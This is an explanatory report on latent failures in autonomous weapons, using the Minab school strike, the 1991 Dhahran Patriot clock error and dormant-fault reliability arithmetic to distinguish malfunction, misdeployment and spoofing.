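# Latent failures in autonomous weapons, and why they are hardest to recognise in emergencies

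## What is a latent failure, and how does it differ from misuse and enemy deception?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armed forces have deployed a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. Like other machines, these weapons can have latent failures. A latent failure is a fault or weakness that is already present in the system but may go unnoticed for months, until some condition triggers its effect. This trigger can be quite ordinary, such as long running time, heavy air traffic or an operating mode that the crew rarely uses.

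A weapon can also go wrong while every part of it works. Commanders may send it to a place or give it a role it is not fit for. This is misdeployment, the form of misuse that matters here. An adversary may also spoof it, which means feeding it false signals to make it misread its surroundings. The results can look identical to the crew, but each cause calls for a different response.

### Weapons that select their own targets

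The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the only change from the 2012 definition was the removal of "human" before "operator", and that the new glossary defines an operator as a person anyway. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the term has no settled meaning, and different groups define it differently. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but no new edition had appeared by early October 2026.

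The more autonomous a weapon is, the less a person can do after activating it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three types of control. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for the operator's approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the operator steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. Scharre's example of the last type is a household thermostat, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

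Existing air defences are the clearest examples of weapons with a human on the loop. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, names two American systems, Phalanx, which protects ships, and Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar, which protects bases. The Department of Defense calls these weapons "operator-supervised", meaning that the operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The department's directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. The ordinary testing rules still apply, but the exempt weapons are the ones that have to work in an emergency, when an attack is under way or expected and the crew has seconds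 or a few minutes to decide.

Loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to attack, come closer to full autonomy. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and according to Ukrainian intelligence it can find and attack targets while out of radio contact. Analysts disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 was fully autonomous when the Libyan government used it against retreating rival forces, and its manufacturer disputes that it was.

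Anduril markets the American Altius drone with an operator on the loop, and by some accounts the drone could carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. The operator's control therefore depends partly on orders, which can change. If a commander removes the approval step, a fault that the operator would have caught there remains in the drone.

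Such a change is under discussion. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, they foresee a move from human-initiated action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. None of these accounts documents a latent failure, but they show that weapons with little or no human control exist, and that human control over a weapon can shrink without any change to its hardware.

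### Failure, accident and latent failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its open-ended list of causes includes equipment problems such as malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. It also includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, which can involve the crew or anyone behind the system. The longest part of the list covers enemy action: cyber attack, infiltration of the supply chain, decoys, jamming, spoofing and other countermeasures. The last entry is unanticipated situations on the battlefield. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes the 2012 version of this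 list, which gives the same causes with slightly different wording on human-machine interaction.

Two details of the current wording matter in an emergency. First, the word "perceived" means that the definition covers a sound weapon that its crew believes to be broken. This is reasonable, because a crew that loses faith in its weapon and switches it off has lost its protection. Second, the wording includes a proviso that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The department wants the weapon to do its job with fewer unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The opposite error is a failure to engage, in which the weapon does not act against a real threat. A safety measure that reduces one of these errors can easily cause the other.

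Scharre defines failure by the operator's intentions alone, as a loss of effective control. This includes cases where nothing has broken, but a program runs exactly as written in a situation its programmers never thought of and attacks something no one wanted to attack. Scharre argues that autonomous systems are brittle in this way because they cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense. A useful definition has to cover both breakdowns and cases like this, so a failure is a loss of intended function, or behaviour other than what the system was designed for or its operators intended. UNIDIR reserves "accident" for failures in which a weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. A gun that does not fire at an incoming missile has failed without causing an accident in that sense.

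UNIDIR's experts also drew up a chart of possible causes at a meeting in April 2016. It lists coding errors, poor design, insufficient testing, poor training, cultural biases and a badly designed interface. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Other causes come from the surroundings, where a civilian object may resemble a target or conditions may change after launch, and from adversaries, who may hack, jam or spoof the weapon. With the entry "testing/validation impossible", the experts conceded that some causes will escape any test programme.

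The chart and the Pentagon's list indicate where a cause may lie, while the psychologist James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes failures by when they arose. Active failures take effect almost at once and usually come from the people at the controls. Designers, managers or maintenance staff introduce latent failures long beforehand, and these do no harm until they combine with other events. If an operator under fire presses the wrong one of two similar buttons that an engineer placed side by side ten years earlier, the operator's mistake is an active failure and the button layout is a latent one. Reason believed that operators mostly inherit defects that other people created.

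Reason wrote about people and organisations, but the idea of a latent failure applies readily to circuits and code. Calling a failure latent doesn't identify its cause, because a worn component, an unsuitable standing order and a weakness that no enemy has yet found can all go unnoticed.

### Three tests for the cause

Three questions distinguish malfunction from misdeployment and spoofing. A malfunction is a failure that has its cause inside the system and can happen without enemy action.

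| Test | Malfunction | Misdeployment | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened with no enemy present? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the weapon inside its design limits? | Yes | No | Yes, as a rule |
| What repairs it? | A fix to the hardware, software, data or learned model | A changed order about place, time, role or settings | A countermeasure to the false signals |

The first test, whether the weapon would still have failed without the enemy, should exclude only what the enemy did to deceive or disrupt the weapon. It should keep the war, the alert and the crowded sky. If the enemy were removed entirely, nobody would have switched the weapon on, and almost every wartime failure would count as the enemy's work. This matters for latent failures because an attack often triggers them by keeping equipment running for days, filling the airspace and pushing crews into modes they seldom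 practise. An attack can therefore expose a fault that the enemy did not cause.

The second test depends on somebody knowing the weapon's limits. Scharre says effective control requires the operator to be able to predict the conditions under which a system will fail, and to be able to correct it. If the designers never established a limit, or never told the users, a commander can hardly respect it. The weapon has still been misdeployed, but the remedy then starts with the designers, who must find the limit and write it down. The limits also cover how much enemy deception the weapon should withstand. The Department of Defense requires these weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a weapon that fails against a trick it was supposed to withstand is itself defective, and needs a fix as well as a countermeasure.

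Several entries on the Pentagon's list belong to different classes depending on the circumstances. Human error is a malfunction if a programmer makes a mistake in the code, and a misdeployment if a headquarters sends the weapon to the wrong sector. A slip at the console during the engagement is a third kind of error, which Reason calls an active failure, and a latent failure may have contributed to it. Degraded communications may come from a bad cable or from enemy jamming. Jamming, decoys and hacking are not strictly spoofing, since a jammer, for example, may drown out a signal without imitating one. But the first test has the same answer for them as for spoofing, and the defender needs a countermeasure against each.

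### One aircraft, three causes

Suppose an air-defence battery is operating with its crew on the loop. Its radar detects an aircraft and opens a track, a running record of the aircraft's position, speed and presumed identity. To identify the aircraft, the battery sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The aircraft is friendly and its transponder answers correctly, but the screen still shows "unknown".

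One explanation is that a component in the receiver weakens after many hours of continuous running, so the reply reaches the antenna but goes no further. This is a malfunction, and it was latent until this week because the battery had never run for so long.

In a second version, the battery is misdeployed. The receiver works, but headquarters moved the battery overnight to a sector where an allied air force flies, and its stored list of friends covers only the old sector. The reply therefore arrives but matches nothing on the list. In a third version, the receiver works and the list is right, but an enemy is transmitting false signals that keep the battery from accepting the genuine reply.

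The crew sees the same thing each time: one symbol, one speed, one heading and a shrinking distance. The missing identity does not prove that the aircraft is hostile in any of the three cases. What the crew ought to do next, however, depends on the cause:

- If the receiver is faulty, the crew should stop relying on it, identify aircraft by voice radio or through a neighbouring unit, and keep the battery from firing on the label alone until a technician has repaired it. Every friendly aircraft that this battery queries may come up as unknown.
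- If the friend list is wrong, a new receiver changes nothing. Headquarters must supply the right list, restrict the battery's fire or move it back. Other batteries that moved under the same order probably have the same problem.
- If an enemy is interfering, the crew needs a countermeasure and should warn its neighbours, because the interference may be the opening of an attack. Shutting the battery down could be just what the enemy hopes for.

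Confusing these cases is dangerous. If a crew mistakes a faulty receiver for enemy interference, it will suspect that the symbol on its screen is part of an enemy plan and be more inclined to fire at a friendly aircraft. A crew that makes the opposite mistake may have dismantled the battery for repair when the attack arrives. Air defences do hit their own side, as when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

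The example depends on a crew that can question the label. When no human is in the loop, the weapon applies its firing rule directly to the label, and people can tell the causes apart only beforehand, in design and testing, or afterwards, in an inquiry.

### Where the classes meet

An enemy can exploit a weakness that might also cause a failure by chance. If recognition software accepts poor-quality signals too readily, a reflection off the sea might fool it, and so might a deliberate transmission. The first event is a malfunction and the second is spoofing, although one correction to the software would prevent both. The tests therefore apply to events rather than to the weaknesses behind them. Scharre lists hacking and enemy manipulation alongside software errors and unexpected interactions with the environment as things that might turn large numbers of autonomous weapons on friendly forces.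 The list doesn't separate enemy action from malfunction, which is no problem for a designer looking for weaknesses to remove, but a crew must make that distinction to decide whether an attack has begun.

Another awkward entry in UNIDIR's chart is the "flash war", in which automated systems set one another off without anyone intending it. Each system has met a situation that its designers did not foresee, and nobody has deceived anybody. The remedy lies in design or in orders about where and when to use the system. The first test correctly rules out spoofing here if it removes only the other side's deception and disruption, and not its presence, since a flash war cannot happen without another side.

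Stale data are a harder case. A map, a friend list or a target file can be correct when someone compiles it and wrong five years later, without any broken part or hostile act. A learned recognition model can become outdated in a similar way as the world grows less like its training data. The best-known recent example did not involve an autonomous weapon.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An earlier Military Times article reported one missile and, according to UN and Iranian officials, at least 168 dead. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval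 installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images, which found that the wall between them was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess.

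Those facts are reasonably firm, but the account of how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials describing an internal Pentagon investigation. They described an accumulation of small errors. For years the main targeting database had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noted changes there in 2019, but according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the notes went into a separate system and the main entry stayed the same. When an order came for an overwhelming opening assault, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, staff compressed hours of checking into minutes using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many feeds and recommends targets. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which recent cuts had shrunk, reviewed the site.

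The role of AI is in dispute. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Former military officials, quoted second-hand by Military Times, blamed humans and the old data they had supplied. The agreement among the September press reports should not count for too much, because Free Press Journal and Zee News both relay one Bloomberg investigation, and the Los Angeles Times account overlaps with it so closely that it is hardly independent confirmation.

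There are few official findings. In September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike on the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The White House dismissed the report. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its own report, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review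 had also fallen behind. As a result, no published American document confirms the account of the stale entry.

If that account is right, the three tests fairly clearly rule out spoofing, since nobody has suggested that Iran deceived the Americans about the school. The missiles appear to have flown where their users sent them. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that this was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge. Whether this was misdeployment or malfunction depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It was misdeployment if the system is only the missile, which worked but was sent to the wrong place, and malfunction if the system is the whole targeting process, including the database with the faulty data.

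The repair also has to be made in the data, since replacing the missile would achieve nothing. Someone has to correct the record, and a routine check has to find other outdated records. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person quoted by Bloomberg. The history also closely fits Reason's description, because a discrepancy lay unnoticed in the files for years until the rush of the first day exposed it.

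People chose the target at Minab, so the case is evidence about old data and hurried checking, but not about a weapon's own judgement. It is still close to what UNIDIR had in mind in 2016, when it warned that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon might prove too narrow once software became closely involved in targeting advice and strike planning before launch. At Minab, a human check of the individual target before the attack failed to catch the out-of-date entry. An autonomous weapon with the same entry in its memory would have attacked without that check.

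### Whether the classes collapse

Minab also supports the objection that failures should not be sorted into types at all, because serious accidents rarely have one cause. UNIDIR argues that many autonomous weapons will be complex and tightly coupled, so that a disturbance in one part passes directly to the next. In such systems, small errors combine in ways that operators cannot see, and it may be unclear which component went wrong. Scharre similarly argues, under the name "normal accidents", that failures in complex systems can become rarer but never disappear. If a disaster happens only because a worn part, a tired crew, a vague order and enemy jamming combine, choosing a single label for it looks arbitrary.

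But a failure can have several causes and still fit one of the classes. An investigator can list every contributing factor, then remove anything the enemy did to deceive or disrupt the weapon. If the remaining factors would still have produced the failure, it was not spoofing. The investigator then considers whether the weapon would also have failed within its design limits. If so, the cause was a malfunction; if not, it was misdeployment. The failure at Minab had many contributing factors, but enemy deception was not among them, so it was not spoofing.

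Some cases are hard to classify with this procedure. For example, a receiver with a slight fault might fail under weak enemy interference that a sound receiver would have withstood. The faulty receiver would have worked without the interference, so the case would strictly count as spoofing. But an inquiry that recorded only spoofing would leave the faulty receiver in service, so it should record both causes and the repair for each.

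The objection still holds when it comes to knowledge, because ruling out causes one by one requires knowing what the possible causes are. UNIDIR observes that operators often cannot detect the hidden interactions in a complex system and can only infer them. Investigators with months and a full set of records may manage that, but a crew with an unknown aircraft thirty seconds away has little to go on besides the label on the screen.

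## How can a fault stay hidden until the weapon is needed?

An air-defence battery spends most of its time waiting, so a broken launcher looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or an enemy missile arrives. Reliability engineers call this kind of fault dormant. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) uses the term for an undetected fault in a component that staff check only at intervals.

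Factories have the same problem with emergency valves and alarms, which may go unused for a year or more. Safety engineers have formulas for how likely such equipment is to have failed by the time someone needs it, and these apply to any machine that sits idle for long periods.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, that a test every T hours finds every fault, and that technicians repair each one immediately. A fault is as likely to arise early in the interval as late, so on average it stays unseen for half the interval. The average chance that a fault is present and unseen is then about

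λT / 2

If a battery develops an average of one fault per 10,000 hours and its crew tests it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has an undetected fault at a random moment is 4.8%. That chance rises from zero just after a test to nearly 10% just before the next one.

The rate of one fault per 10,000 hours is only an illustration. *Failure Mode Reasoning* assigns one kind of sensor fault a rate of 50 per billion hours. With a test every two years, the chance that this fault is present when the sensor is needed is about 0.04%. But a weapon has many parts, and if 2,000 of them had this fault rate and each could disable the weapon, their combined rate would be one fault per 10,000 hours.

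The obvious remedy is a second channel, meaning duplicate equipment that can do the job alone, so that the system fails only if both channels are faulty at once. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives a 0.25% chance of that, but this is slightly too low. If the crew tests both channels on the same day, both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on the international standard for safety equipment, gives the average unseen time as T/2 after the first failure and T/3 after the second, where T is the time between tests. With a failure rate of λ, the chance that both channels have failed is (λT)²/3, or about 0.3%.

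This assumes that the channels fail independently, and often they don't. Both may contain connectors from the same bad batch, or the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several channels at once, and engineers allow for it with a "beta factor", the share of faults that affect every channel. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) uses this factor to divide each failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part. If a tenth of the faults are shared, the independent part contributes about 0.27% and the shared part 0.5%, for a total of about 0.8%.

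| Channels | Chance that all are dead, no shared faults | Chance that all are dead, one fault in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| Three | 0.025% | 0.52% |

A third channel makes the system more than ten times as reliable if faults are independent, but it hardly helps if some are shared, because nearly all of the remaining 0.52% comes from the shared part, which adding identical channels can't reduce. The one-tenth share is again an illustration. Real shares have to come from experience in service. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports beta factors derived from such experience in a research project for the petroleum industry.

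### Faults that tests miss

The formula also assumes a perfect test. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test partial if it detects some failures and leaves others latent, and notes that fully testing some safety devices would damage or destroy them. An interceptor missile is an extreme case, because nobody can test-fire its rocket motor and then return the missile to the launcher.

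*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* therefore gives a separate rate to faults that only a real demand reveals. For these, the interval between tests is the whole time the weapon waits for its first real use. Suppose the test run every 1,000 hours misses a tenth of the battery's faults, and the battery stands ready for 20,000 hours, a little over two years. The missed faults arise only once per 100,000 hours, but they can accumulate for 20,000 hours, so the average chance that one is present is about 10%. This is twice the 5% that the original calculation gave for all faults together, even though the test can still find nine faults out of ten.

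Crews also do a lot of informal testing. Sailors on a warship listen for odd noises from the diesel engines, and may notice water or particles in the oil while the readings are still within limits. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, argued that uncrewed ships lose these early warnings. Sensors can replace some of them, but the computers that monitor the power and cooling systems also depend on those systems to run. If a cable shakes loose in rough seas, it can't be reconnected until someone comes aboard.

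Panter and Falcone mention a 2021 US Navy request for a generator that could run for more than 4,000 hours without scheduled maintenance. If a fault arises once per 10,000 hours on average and only maintenance would reveal it, the chance that it is present, averaged over a 4,000-hour interval, is about 18%. They rely on engineering judgement and a few examples, and give no failure counts. But the mechanism they describe is plausible, and it applies to any weapon that loses its crew, because the operators are the people who would have noticed that something sounded wrong.

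### Software faults and their triggers

Software doesn't wear out, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A coding error is in every copy of the program from the day of installation and has no effect until its trigger occurs. If both channels run the same program, they share all its errors. A test finds an error only if it reproduces the trigger, no matter how often the crew repeats the test.

A fault may appear only under heavy load. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how the US Air Force's planning software began to fail during the Kabul airlift of August 2021, when there were more flights than its developers had planned for. The developers put in fixes within 12 hours. A fault may also appear only in a particular operating mode. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* switched the navigation system to a backup mode that allowed crew at different stations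 to take over the steering. The crew became confused about who controlled what, the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

The best-documented trigger for a hidden fault in a weapon is the length of time the system has been running. A fault triggered this way disabled an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf War.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. Its computer had been running continuously for more than 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

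The Patriot's internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's position the computer needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, for the same reason that nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal: the digits go on forever. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, and the computer cut off the rest. As the computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the stored number was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million:

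stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds. Dividing by 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576, gives an error of 0.343 seconds.

The slow clock alone does not explain the failure, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to track a missile. If both readings are a third of a second slow, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses one second apart, about a millionth of a second would remain, which is far too little to matter.

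According to Skeel, a harmless old inaccuracy became dangerous when programmers corrected only part of it. The original software was some 20 years old, and programmers modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one, which left the whole 0.343-second error in the answer.

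The wrong time then misdirected the radar. After detecting an object that might be a Scud, the Patriot calculated a "range gate", the region of sky where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and went on tracking it. GAO calculated how far the gate moved as the running time increased:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
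|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The figure of 687 metres does not match the speed GAO gives elsewhere. Its text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, about 1,676 metres per second, and at that speed the missile would travel about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. But every row of the table implies a speed close to 2,000 metres per second. GAO doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear which speed is right for this missile. Skeel's estimate, "more than half a kilometer", fits both distances, and either was enough to lose the target.

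Project officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Data from Israeli batteries showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours. If this extrapolation is right, Alpha Battery had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 hours before the fatal one arrived.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds, but that was too slow during the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on internal Army documents, describes a battalion commander watching on a monitor as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. He could see that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. At the speed GAO gives, a Scud covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds.

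Army investigators said they would never know for certain why the battery failed to fire, but called the software fault the most likely explanation. GAO gives the same cause without that reservation, and its staff checked the relevant machine instructions themselves. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, describes an interceptor that missed because the computer had misaimed it, but GAO states that the battery never engaged the Scud. Even a working battery might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

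In the terms of this report, Dhahran was a failure to engage with no sign of spoofing. It is harder to decide whether it was a malfunction or a misdeployment. The Army had designed the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, so 100 hours in a fixed position against a Mach 5 missile looks like use outside its limits. But Ladkin points out that GAO mentions no formal limit on running time. The Army had also spent months adapting the software to this role, and the permanent repair was a change to the code. Malfunction therefore seems the better label, although a clear limit on running time would also have prevented the deaths.

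The Patriot of 1991 could operate in manual or automatic mode, but the choice of mode mattered little at Dhahran. A person who must approve each shot, or who can stop one, cannot supply a track that the computer has lost. The evidence from Dhahran therefore applies to weapons with no human in the loop better than evidence from most cases does. If anything, a fully autonomous battery would be worse off, because no operator would be there to question why the radar was not following the target.

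### What testing cannot prove

Test results prove less than people tend to assume. If a weapon fails in a fraction p of its engagements, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is more interceptors than anyone fires in testing. If one trial failed, they would need about 47,000 in all.

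Simulation makes it practical to run that many trials, but the rule holds only if the trials are representative of real use. If testers at the time of Dhahran had run 30,000 simulated engagements, restarting the computer before each one, the clock error would have been negligible every time and the Patriot would have passed. The results would have been good evidence about a freshly started battery, but they would not have shown how one performed after running for four days.

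Peacetime trials also differ from emergencies in ways that are easy to overlook. Ding cites criticism that in tests of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, threats came only from a predictable area and crews could tell a test was about to begin when other aircraft left the range. Congressional auditors found that the Navy was testing Aegis at a land site that could not launch missiles, and that the tested version differed from the one in service. According to Ding, the historian Rebecca Slayton has shown that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests than for real use.

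Updates add a further difficulty, because a clean record applies only to the version that was running at the time. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and Skeel's account shows that even a correction can trigger an old fault. Strictly, each new version needs its own 30,000 trials. In practice, engineers carry over some confidence from the old version, but how much depends on how well they understand what the change affects.

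Engineers can also find faults by inspecting code. An engineer who read the Patriot's code with long running times in mind could have found the clock error without firing anything, and GAO's staff later confirmed it by studying the instructions. Ladkin argues that either of two ordinary precautions would have prevented the failure: storing the time in a suitable number format, or measuring it from a recent event instead of from start-up. Such inspection can rule out a whole class of faults at once, which no number of trials can do. It works less well for learned models, because engineers can't work out their behaviour by reading lines of code in the same way.

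After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. This was the right test, but the Army knew to run it because of what had happened at Dhahran.

### Why the repair came too late

The Army knew about the clock error before the attack. Its Patriot office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The Associated Press story reports that the Army sent operators no alert bulletins, which is hard to reconcile with this message. The new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February according to the Army documents, and Dhahran on 26 February according to GAO. Both dates may be right, because the tape still had to travel within the country.

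The Army had known about the fault for two weeks, and had a repair for nine days, when the soldiers died. Accident researchers offer three explanations for such cases, and the evidence from Dhahran partly supports and partly counts against each of them.

Scharre applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to autonomous weapons. In this theory, tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can quickly grow into a disaster, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. No organisation can fully meet both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable. Ding rejects this explanation for Dhahran because technicians understood the cause and had a fix. His objection is fair for the last two weeks but not for the time before. The failure needed an old rounding error, a new routine that corrected only part of the program,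 and a battery that ran for days, and each was harmless without the others. Perrow's theory accounts for this kind of unforeseen interaction much better than it explains why nobody restarted the computer.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied organisations that run dangerous technology safely, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They attribute the good record to habits like deferring to experts whatever their rank and investigating small failures before they grow. GAO's findings suggest that a better organisational culture could have prevented the failure at Dhahran, though Ding argues otherwise. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown, while the Israelis used them and found the shift. Army officials then had figures from which they could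 easily have calculated the 20-hour limit, but they did not. A warning to restart every few hours would have taken almost no effort. The commanders' fear of a shutdown was reasonable in wartime, but without recorders they had no access to the evidence that their batteries were losing the ability to track missiles.

Ding's own explanation starts earlier, with how the armed forces buy and develop software. They often use a waterfall process, in which contractors complete the requirements, design, coding and testing one after another and hear from operators only near the end. As a result, confusing screens reach the field, developers overlook ways in which crews will use the system, and faults that operators report late are too expensive to correct. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, before most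 operators have seen the system.

Before the failure at Dhahran, the Patriot's developers did not expect anyone to run the system for more than several hours, so they treated fixing the clock error as less important than other improvements. Army officials dismissed the Israeli experience as untypical. A programmer in regular contact with the batteries in Saudi Arabia would have known that many stood in permanent positions, and might well have asked how often the crews switched them off.

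Ding favours revising software in short cycles with constant feedback from users, but that remedy looks less secure in this case. The six wartime modifications already resemble such cycles more than a waterfall, and according to Skeel, one of them made the clock error harmful. The Patriot office also wrote its correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data. The main weakness was therefore the office's failure to learn how crews were using the weapon, and then to tell them plainly what to do while they waited for the new software, rather than the speed of repair. Ding's article uses Dhahran only as an introductory illustration, and its detailed case studies concern other events.

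An unforeseen interaction probably created the danger, and poor communication between developers and crews allowed it to persist. Experts may divide the blame differently because the three theories cover different periods and are largely compatible.

### When the maker may know more than the buyer

At Dhahran the users knew how long the batteries were running, but the developers did not. Developers can also know things that users do not. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) describes a dispute over whether an American company, Shield AI, concealed defects in its V-BAT, an uncrewed military aircraft that takes off vertically.

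Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. In February 2026 the company announced it would pause flights for several weeks to find the causes of a run of crashes. A former product manager, Jacob Miller, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports and used the results to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and several foreign governments. He also alleges that during one test the company told the Greek military that a drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it.

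Shield AI says it believes Miller's claims lack merit and that it will contest them. It says mishaps are common for this kind of drone and that its customers have had only 10 since early 2025. Miller is suing the company, which he says fired him for raising safety concerns, so he has a stake in the outcome. Reuters reviewed his complaint and interviewed 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, but it reports no finding by a court or regulator on whether anyone altered the records.

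The two crash counts are consistent because they cover different fleets. A test fleet would also be expected to crash more often, since part of its purpose is to find weaknesses. But a buyer who sees only the 10 customer mishaps cannot know what brought down the 50 other aircraft, or whether the same faults remain in the aircraft on offer. If Miller's allegations are true, the faults were latent only from the buyer's point of view. Ding's theory is mainly about operators' knowledge failing to reach developers, so it would need extending to cover a maker that withholds test results from customers.

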